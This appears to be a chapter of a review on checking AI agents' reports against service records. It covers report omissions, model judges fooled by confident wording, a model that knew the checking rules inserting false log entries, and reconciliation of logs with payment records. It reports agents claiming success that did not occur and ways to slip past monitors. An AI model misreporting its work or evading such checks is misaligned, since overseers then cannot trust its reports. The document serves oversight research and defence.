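In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader learns what matters, which counting mentions doesn't establish. In their method, CTXGAP, a reader takes an exam on the agent's work.

1. An agent repairs a fault in a real software project, in four stages, and reports to the user at each one.
2. A model goes through the full record, including tool outputs and the agent's reasoning. It lists facts such as failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks, and turns a sample of them into questions with reference answers.
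3. A reader, also a model, answers the questions from the reports alone and then from fuller versions of the record.
4. A judge model gives each answer full, half or no credit.

On 4,799 questions about 37 repairs, the scores were:

| Who answered, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| Reader with the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Reader with everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| Reader with the full record | 92.7% |
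| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

While repairing Django, a framework for building websites, the agent realised that its change could cause a server error. With certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then used another device might get an error page instead of being logged out normally. The reports didn't describe this condition, and the reader who had only the reports never found it.

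The full-record reader had a built-in advantage because the questions came from the record and Xu and colleagues dropped those that reader could not answer at all. But dropping them widened the gap by only about half a point.

A more serious objection is that summaries are supposed to leave things out, so a score of 52% is a failing only if the missing facts are ones a supervisor needs. Two models, which did not see how the reader had scored, labelled 200 of the questions for relevance to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 that both labelled relevant, the reader scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. That gap of 36 points is nearly as large as the overall gap of 41, so the reports did little to favour the relevant facts. It would be better to have real supervisors choose the relevant questions, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents omit only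 trivia.

Lack of space explains only part of the gap. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, the reader's score rose from 67% to 75% on the questions used for that comparison. The gap also remained when the work succeeded. At the final stage of 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, the reader scored 57% from the reports and 92% from the full record.

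Many of the missing facts appeared in the reports, but too vaguely to be useful. Two human annotators estimated that such cases accounted for 55% to 59% of the gap. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact didn't raise the reader's score, but the score was 19 points higher with the evidence behind the fact than with the bare mention. In the billing job, "there was an issue with one payment" refers to the timeout, but finance can't tell from it which customer to look up or whether it's safe to bill again.

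An overseer with a specific question should therefore ask the agent while it still has the job in its context. The 93.6% means that agents usually know what their records contain, but not that they know what happened to B's money.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the log as the truth, as do Xu and colleagues. The 37% figure from Yang and colleagues mostly relies on the same assumption. None of these figures shows how often reports are wrong about the actual effects.

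### Model judges and simple classifiers

Few operators can check every report by hand. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the most common way to monitor an agent is to ask another language model whether the run succeeded. Advani tested how well these judges separate false successes from real ones.

The measure was AUROC, which concerns ranking. Suppose a judge gives every run a suspicion score *s*. Pick one false success and one real success at random. Then

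AUROC = P(*s*_false > *s*_real) + ½ P(*s*_false = *s*_real)

A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always finds the false success more suspicious gets 1. These were the best results for each judge across five prompts and, for some judges, an extra test with the task specification:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 |
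| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.538 |
| Simple classifier, on tasks it had not seen | 0.825 |

Sonnet did best when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving Sonnet the full task specification brought no improvement (0.632). The judges rated runs with assertive closings as more complete regardless of the outcome, so they seem to have taken confident language as evidence of completion.

The classifier is much cruder. It counts words and word pairs in the closing message, gives more weight to rarer ones, and combines the counts using decision trees trained on labelled runs. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

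The classifier learns how agents tend to phrase things when they fail at these particular tasks, and it doesn't check the database either. It scored only 0.67 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. A related classifier recovered to about 0.8 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both judges and classifiers changed in 20–25% of cases. Training agents to satisfy such a classifier would probably make their wording more convincing without reducing failures.

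Advani also reports that if people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is misleading. The share of false successes in each test pool follows from the published figures:

share of false successes = flagged share × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged runs that were false successes, so the classifier's 50% precision means half of its alarms were false. Recall is the share of false successes that were flagged. Multiplying the share of runs flagged by precision and dividing by recall gives the share of all runs that were false successes. This is about 7% for the classifier's runs (10% × 50% / 72%) and about 45% for the judge's (10% × 58% / 13%). Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the judge's runs could find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share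 of false successes, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

The judges in this test are now dated, and newer ones have done better on other material. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 and a Claude Opus model judged whether web agents had succeeded in 292 runs, with an AUROC of about 0.92. They had access to the contents of the final web page, which can show the task's result. Unintended side effects were harder to detect. The small, fast judges tested on them scored at most 35% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

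GPT-6 Astra did fairly well at checking coding reports against their records. When Yang and colleagues only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave it their classification of typical misreports and had it check each claim against the records, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

Nobody appears to have repeated Advani's comparison using a current model. As *Structural Baselines Matter* explains, success in these customer-service tests depends on the final state of the database, which the conversation may not reveal. A better model would still face this basic difficulty. The paper's own judge, a small Mistral model, flagged 97% of runs as failures, including all 64 successes.

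How well a judge detects faults depends largely on what it is given to read. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because their text was the same. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Anyone testing a judge should therefore also run it on clean versions of the same runs.

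Even the whole trace can lack the fact needed to judge what the agent did. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an agent that sends a slide deck to an email group, as instructed. The trace looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company, and only a query of its membership reveals this. In a case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two ordinary judges passed the run, but a verifier that read the device's media store found the extra clips. The same judges would miss a duplicate charge to B in the same way.

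*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write a checking program for each task in advance. On τ²-bench, the program reads the conversation and the database before and after the run. If a requirement can be checked in the database, the program uses the database rather than the conversation, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. On 58 tasks, the programs' verdicts agreed well with the official ones (κ = 0.79, counting missing verdicts as errors). But most of the test runs were constructed for the purpose, and real attempts may be harder to judge. The programs also tended to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

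For now, a judge or classifier is most useful for deciding which reports to check first. The check itself should use the service's records.

### A report that someone can check

An agent can make that check much easier by giving each effect its own line, with one of three statuses.

- Done: the service has confirmed the effect, or a lookup shows it.
- Not done: the harness never sent the request, or the service refused it and no earlier attempt can still go through.
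- Unknown: anything else, including a timeout, a server error on a write, or a request that the service has accepted but not finished.

Each line also needs a reference that anyone with access to the service can look up without the agent's help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 paper on agents in different environments, lists transaction receipts and database fields among the evidence that doesn't depend on a model's account. If the outcome is unknown, there may be no receipt, so the reference has to be something the agent sent with the request, such as an invoice number.

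Suppose the charge to B has timed out, the billing service doesn't accept idempotency keys, and the agent has decided not to email finance until it knows the result. The report would contain:

| Effect | Status | Reference | Evidence and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge A $100 | Done | Charge 7301, invoice 1041 | Service confirmed it at 10:02 |
| Charge B $100 | Unknown | Invoice 1042 | Sent at 10:04, timed out; no charge found at 10:06, but the request may still go through. Do not bill again before checking with the payment company |
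| Charge C $100 | Done | Charge 7302, invoice 1043 | Service confirmed it at 10:07 |
| Email to finance | Not done | Finance inbox, invoices 1041–1043 | Never sent; waiting for the result on B |

An agent might write: "I charged A and C. There was an issue with B's payment, so I haven't emailed finance yet." Nothing in that message is false, but the reader can't tell whether B still owes money.

The harness should fill in the status and the reference, and the model can add the explanation. The harness can work from its own list of started and completed actions and mark every write as unknown until a response or lookup meets the definition of "done" or "not done". Some automatic checkers already have a third category. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026) can return success, failure or "uncertain", and *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes certificates that list whatever the checker could not resolve.

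The definitions also have to cover scripts. If the agent ran a billing script that printed only "done", the report should list the script with the status "unknown".

There is some evidence that asking for specific contents helps. When Xu and colleagues added a structured summary to the agents' reports, the reader's score rose from 51% to 60%. A summary targeted at the kinds of facts earlier reports had left out raised it to 69% but added about 5,700 characters. In the rewriting test, which kept total length the same, targeted reports did no better than ordinary ones, so much of the gain may come from the extra text. None of these experiments tested whether readers look up the references, which is the billing table's main purpose.

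A correct reference can still mislead. Charge 7301 proves that A paid at least once, but if the transport delivered the request twice, there is a second charge with a different number, and the line for A is true but incomplete. The reader should therefore search for invoice 1041 and count the charges, rather than only opening charge 7301.

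## Matching the agent's records against outside records

You can check whether A paid invoice 1041 exactly once by searching the payment company's records for it and counting the charges. Reconciliation means doing this for every item and explaining every difference. Stripe's *Accounting reconciliation 101* describes the process for a company's accounts, in which the company gathers its books and the bank's statement, matches them line by line, investigates any mismatches, confirms that the balances agree and signs off. For an agent, the action trace serves as the books and the service's effect ledger as the bank statement.

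### The procedure

1. Choose an independent record, meaning one that neither the agent nor the harness writes or can change. A spreadsheet of payments that the agent fills in will agree with the agent's log whatever happened to the money.
2. Choose an identifier that appears on both sides. An idempotency key works well if the service stores it with the charge, and an invoice number works if each invoice leads to one charge. Customer and amount are not enough, because B may owe $100 on two invoices.
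3. Choose a cutoff time. The reconciliation covers every request sent before the cutoff, but the comparison itself waits until late charges have had time to appear.
4. Match in both directions. Look up each log entry in the service's records, then look up each charge in the log, and let each entry or charge count towards only one match.
5. Sort the differences by type, such as a second charge or a charge logged as a failure.
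6. Follow each difference until someone can explain it. Record any correction as a new entry, so that the original stays readable.

The two directions correspond to two things that auditors test separately. *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's evidence standard for audits of US public companies, distinguishes occurrence (recorded transactions took place) from completeness (the records include every transaction that belongs in them). Looking up log entries in the outside records tests occurrence, and looking up outside charges in the log tests completeness.

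The identifier needed to match the two sets of records is often missing. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls from coding agents that run on GitHub's servers. They could link sessions to the pull requests (proposed code changes) the agents worked on, but the events on a pull request's timeline don't identify the session or log entry that produced them. Confirming that a logged comment appeared therefore requires matching it by text and time, which is unreliable if two sessions posted similar comments.

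Log entries also need enough detail to be matched to outside records. An entry that reads only "charge created", for example, can't be matched to any customer. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not its arguments or results, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found the same gap in a draft internet standard on identity for AI agents. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient.

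### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 1,000 charges to make, each for a different invoice. The trace logs 985 successes and 15 failures. The operator gets the payment company's records and matches them by invoice number:

| Trace | Payment company's records | Cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | One charge | 983 | None |
| Success | Two charges | 1 | Duplicate charge |
| Success | No charge | 1 | Missing charge |
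| Failure | No charge | 9 | None |
| Failure | One charge | 6 | Charge logged as a failure |
| No entry | One charge | 3 | Unlogged charge |

The company's records contain 983 + 2 + 6 + 3 = 994 charges, 9 more than the 985 successes in the trace. This difference understates the 11 errors, because the one missing charge cancels one of the ten extra charges in the total.

Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, writes this comparison in terms of two collections that can contain repeats. *D* holds the effects that took place, and *S* holds the log entries that record a success. *D* \ *S* is whatever remains of *D* after removing one effect for each matching entry, and *S* \ *D* is the reverse. In the example,

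|*D*| − |*S*| = |*D* \ *S*| − |*S* \ *D*| = 10 − 1 = 9

while the number of errors is

|*D* \ *S*| + |*S* \ *D*| = 10 + 1 = 11.

With ten missing charges instead of one, the totals would agree exactly and there would be 20 errors.

Matching in one direction finds some of the 11:

| Where the check starts | What it asks | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 985 logged successes | Is there a charge? | 1 | 10 |
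| 985 logged successes | Is there exactly one charge? | 2 | 9 |
| All 1,000 log entries | Is the number of charges what the entry implies? | 8 | 3 |
| 994 charges | Is there a success entry that no other charge has used? | 10 | 1 |
| Both sides | Both of the last two questions | 11 | 0 |

Checking each log entry against the charges, however carefully, won't reveal the three unlogged charges, because no log entry corresponds to them. Checking each charge against the log will also miss the logged success, because it has no corresponding charge.

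When time is short, the failure entries are the best place to start. In an invented log of 1,000 entries, six of the 15 failures and two of the 985 successes are wrong, so checking only the failures finds six of the eight errors. Timeouts tend to produce the same pattern in real logs because harnesses record them as failures even when the action went through.

Each type of difference needs its own follow-up. The operator should refund the duplicate after confirming that it isn't a payment for another invoice. The missing charge may still go through, so the operator should check with the payment company before billing again. For the six charges logged as failures, the operator should correct the books and not send a new bill. The operator also has to find out who made the three unlogged charges, since another script or an employee may use the same account. Nine customers still owe money, but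 an operator who trusted the trace and billed all 15 failures again would charge the other six customers twice.

Payment companies use a similar method on a much larger scale. *Financial reconciliation when you're managing a ledger* describes systems at Cash App and Square that check whether an outside party agrees with every movement of money. Stripe's *Ledger* explains how the company gives each charge a temporary account. Creating the charge puts the amount into the account, and releasing the money to the merchant takes it out. If an account still has a balance after the charge should have finished, an event is missing, late or wrong. When a release names the wrong merchant, two accounts are left with balances. A total across all the accounts could hide this error, but a search for accounts with nonzero balances finds both.

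### Late entries and false alarms

The agent's log and the outside record rarely update at the same moment. Suppose the agent spreads its 1,000 charges evenly over a day and the payment company's export runs ten minutes behind. At midnight, about seven charges (1,000 × 10/1,440) are in the log but not yet in the export. With the one charge that is really missing, the reconciliation reports eight missing charges, seven of them false alarms. If the next day's run covers only that day's log, it reports the same seven again, this time as unlogged, because they are now in the export but have no entry in that day's log.

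Sorting both the agent's records and the outside records by the time of the request prevents the second set of alarms. To prevent the first set, the software can mark an unmatched item as pending and raise an alarm only if it is still unmatched after the usual delay. Stripe uses past data to calculate an expected arrival time for each type of account, and treats an event that hasn't appeared by then as possibly missing.

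Waiting also delays the discovery of real errors. Stripe reports that it fully records and verifies 99.99% of its dollar volume within four days. It processed $18.6 billion over one Black Friday weekend. If the same share applied that weekend, nearly $1.9 million was still unverified after four days.

Comparing records too early can also produce a false match. If B's charge times out, the trace records a failure, which matches the payment company's records as long as they show no charge. If the charge commits an hour later, the records no longer match, but software that has already closed the item won't detect the change. Failures therefore need a second check after the longest delay the service allows, or after a generous estimate of that delay if the service doesn't publish a limit.

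### Continuous reconciliation

Some software repeatedly compares the desired state with the actual state and automatically corrects any differences. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, works this way. If an operator asks for three copies of a program and one crashes, a controller detects that only two are running and starts another.

This is much riskier for charges, because the controller may read an old state. Suppose the desired state is that B has paid $100. The controller checks once a minute and makes at most one correction per check, but each change takes three minutes to appear in the lookup. It can send charges and refunds of $100, and the service doesn't block repeats.

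| Minute | What the lookup shows B has paid | Correction | What B has really paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Charge | $100 |
| 1 | $0 | Charge | $200 |
| 2 | $0 | Charge | $300 |
| 3 | $100 | None | $300 |
| 4 | $200 | Refund | $200 |
| 5 | $300 | Refund | $100 |
| 6 | $300 | Refund | $0 |
| 7 | $200 | Refund | −$100 |
| 8 | $100 | None | −$100 |
| 9 | $0 | Charge | $0 |

By minute 7 the company has paid B $100, and the cycle continues. At minute 8 the lookup shows the desired state, although it is wrong by $200. Checking more often makes the problem worse, because if changes take *λ* minutes to appear and the controller checks every *h* minutes, it sends *λ*/*h* charges, rounded up, before the first one appears.

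Fresh reads reduce the risk of duplicate writes but don't eliminate it. Li tested a wrapper that checked the service's current state, with no lag, before letting an agent repeat a write. When the original request committed 90 seconds late, 46% of runs with the wrapper still ended with a duplicate, compared with 61% without it. Duplicates remained because even a fresh read can't show a write that hasn't committed yet.

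A controller should therefore keep a list of its unfinished corrections and count them as done until a record shows otherwise. In the table, that rule would have stopped it after the first charge. The controller can also give every correction for one invoice the same idempotency key, so that the second and third attempts don't create new charges. For emails and other irreversible actions, it is safer for the controller to report the difference and leave the correction to a person.

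### Ranking the evidence

When two records disagree, it matters who wrote each one and who could have changed it since. For the question of whether B paid, a reasonable order is:

| Record | Who wrote it | Who could alter it before an auditor reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company's records, obtained directly from the company | Payment company | Payment company |
| The same records, passed on by the operator | Payment company | Payment company and operator |
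| Log of a gateway or system recorder outside the harness | Another team at the operator | Whoever administers that machine |
| Action trace | Harness | Whoever runs the harness |
| Final report | Model | Whoever runs the harness |

The order follows general rules in the PCAOB standard. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. A newer paragraph covers the table's second row. If a company provides electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must find out how the company received and processed it, and test either whether the company changed it or the controls that would prevent changes. This paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

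The standard also states that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. For example, the final report can't make up for a poor trace, because the model wrote the report from the trace. The standard also states that asking a company's own staff is never sufficient evidence by itself, and an overseer would be wise to apply the same rule to an agent's answers.

### Should service records outrank the trace?

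The outside service's records arguably rank first because the effect happens in that service. If the payment company's database contains a charge to B, then B owes the money or has paid it, whatever the harness logged. The payment company also has no stake in whether the agent looks competent. And most of the faults described so far, such as lost acknowledgements, silent retries and redelivery, cause errors in the trace but not in the service's records.

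A service's record may not show whether the agent was responsible for an action, which limits its use as a check on the agent's log. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record is reliable evidence that an email left, but it doesn't identify the sender. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) treats relevance and reliability as interrelated, because the more relevant information can come from the less reliable source.

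Services also make mistakes and aren't always impartial. A payment company that charged B twice through its own fault has a reason to blame the agent. If the agent's trace and a network log both show one request, they are important evidence for the operator.

The service's records should take precedence on whether an effect happened, how many times and for what amount, while the trace should take precedence on what the agent tried to do and which instruction led to it. This ranking determines only which source to assume is right until the discrepancy is resolved. When two sources are inconsistent, the PCAOB standard requires the auditor to do whatever work is necessary to resolve the matter, and choosing the higher-ranked source does not resolve it.

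### What signatures and hash chains show

Many products offer tamper-evident logs. In the usual design, each entry *r* comes with a hash *h*, computed from the entry and the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁ ∥ *rᵢ*)

where ∥ means that the two pieces are joined together. If someone later changes the entry for B's charge, its hash no longer fits, and neither does any hash after it. A digital signature shows in addition which key signed the log. But whoever holds the log and the signing key can rewrite an entry and recompute the whole chain. To prevent this, the operator has to give a recent hash to an outside party, so that a rewritten chain won't match it.

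These measures protect entries only after the harness writes them. If the harness writes "timed out" but B has paid, the chain preserves "timed out" unchanged. Dai, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Hearsay* (2026) with a coding agent whose harness kept a hash chain over its own record. They made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

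A chain can't show that a log is complete either, and Zhao gives a short proof. Suppose every email the agent sent in some period had the required approval. In a second possible history, everything is the same except that the agent also sent one email without approval and logged nothing about it. The log, its signatures and any hashes stored elsewhere are identical in both histories. A rule that uses only those records must give the same result for both, so it can never correctly certify that every email had approval. Finding a violation is easier, because one reliable record of an unapproved email is enough, provided the list of approvals is complete.

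Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They also found records that were unintentionally incomplete. SWE-agent, a coding agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls, asks the model for just one, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason.

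Careful reading often missed such changes. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to different readers. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Checking the harness's record against a second record worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between harness and model, and the programs the harness started, in a ledger the harness couldn't write to. They then matched the two records in both directions. On runs with a new vendor's model, with the matching rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

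In the test, rules fixed in advance flagged 37 of 115 clean records from an earlier set, mostly because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model and so was missing from the model's side of the ledger. Any new comparison will probably turn up similar harmless differences at first. The test also had a model that knew the rules try to add false statements to the records. All 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence passed, because the check let two sentences match the same ledger entry. A stricter version counted each ledger entry only once and, after a small repair, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. Without one-to-one matching, a reconciliation can miss a duplicate charge in the same way, because both charges match the same entry.

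Like any recorder on the agent's side, this ledger could show that the harness had hidden a request to charge B, but not whether B paid.

### Approvals, stop orders and intent

One human approval can lead to two effects. Suppose an approver agrees to "charge customer B $100", the client library retries after a lost acknowledgement, and B pays twice. The approval log is correct, and the approver correctly understood what they approved. To check whether people control an agent's actions, an overseer therefore has to match each effect to a separate approval as well as count the approvals.

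Zhao works through a policy that requires each outgoing email with an attachment to be covered by a grant. A grant is a permission that a signed-in person approves on a separate server, and it names the recipient and contains a fingerprint of the attachment. In one case, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the server held no grant for it. The agent's side wrote that confirmation, so it doesn't count as approval, and the case is a violation if the server's log is complete.

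The grant specifies what the agent may send and to whom, but the policy as written doesn't limit how often. If the mail service delivered the same email twice, both copies would fall within the grant and the agent would pass. A grant for an action that shouldn't repeat also needs a limit on the number of uses, and the service or gateway has to enforce it.

An approval can also go out of date before the agent acts. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a log that stores each approval with the facts the approver saw. In its example, a junior employee approves a case with three known exceptions. When a fourth appears, the current facts no longer match the stored ones, so software can detect that the approval is based on old information. For B, the facts shown to the approver should include any earlier charge whose outcome is still unknown.

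A stop order doesn't recall requests the agent has already sent. If an agent sends 20 charges a minute and each takes 30 seconds to commit, about ten have been sent but not yet committed at any moment. An operator who stops the agent at 10:00:00 should expect about ten charges with later times in the payment company's records, even if the agent obeyed immediately. To check whether it did, the operator has to compare the time of the order with the time each request was sent, which is better taken from the trace or a network log.

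Revoking the agent's credentials blocks new requests, but the service may still carry out those it has accepted, so a count taken at the moment of the stop can be too low. The operator should cancel pending requests where the service allows it, wait until the rest must have finished, and then reconcile the records.

A mismatch also doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. Metere, who promotes a product built around comparing logs with effects, calls any logged success without a matching effect "audit forgery" and describes it as using the log to fabricate evidence. The missing charge in the worked example fits that definition, but the service may have crashed after accepting the request, or the export may have been late. The formal version also classifies any case where *D* and *S* each contain something the other lacks as the agent acting on the wrong target. The whole worked example would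 get that label, even if none of the 11 errors involved a wrong customer.

Neutral names such as "logged, no effect found" leave the cause open until somebody has investigated it. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as messages showing that the model received notice of the failed charge and then reported success, though even these may reflect carelessness. According to Zhao, people's intent can't be established either, because neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the approver understood.

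### Where reconciliation stops working

Some effects leave no record that an overseer can read. An agent may post to a platform that can't list its posts, or make a phone call that nobody records. Copying confidential data out of a system changes nothing in that system, so comparing stored changes shows no difference, which is why Metere excludes this case. Matching records later won't find these effects, so the operator has to block the serious ones or arrange in advance to log them.

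Two records can also agree because both came from the same faulty source. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The ledger of model traffic contained the same false result as the log, so comparing the two revealed no discrepancy. The test program's exit code, which the researchers had recorded separately, exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Before relying on a match, an auditor should trace both records to where they were first written. If a finance dashboard gets its payment data from the agent's log, its agreement with that log is not evidence that the payments were made.

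Reconciliation also takes storage and staff time. The ledger that Dai and colleagues tested needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and the way they stored it took 2.78 times as much. Staff time probably matters more. If an operator makes 10,000 charges a day, 0.1% of them raise an alarm and each alarm takes 15 minutes to explain, somebody spends two and a half hours a day explaining alarms. Reconciling a sample takes less time, but a sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Checking all the large charges and all the failures finds more errors for the same effort, but according to the PCAOB standard, results from items chosen this way can't be projected onto the rest.

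### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

The logging rule in the European Union's AI Act requires much less than reconciliation. Under *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months.

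Among high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for those that identify people remotely by their biometric features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to the following dates:

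| System | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III), such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, and one that only sends invoices probably isn't.

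Zhao points out that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records, written by whom, would settle a particular claim about an agent. Its text does not require a provider to compare the log with an outside record, so a log that lists B's charge only as "timed out" could comply even though B had paid twice. Technical standards on logging may add more detailed requirements, but European and international standards bodies were still completing them in September 2026.
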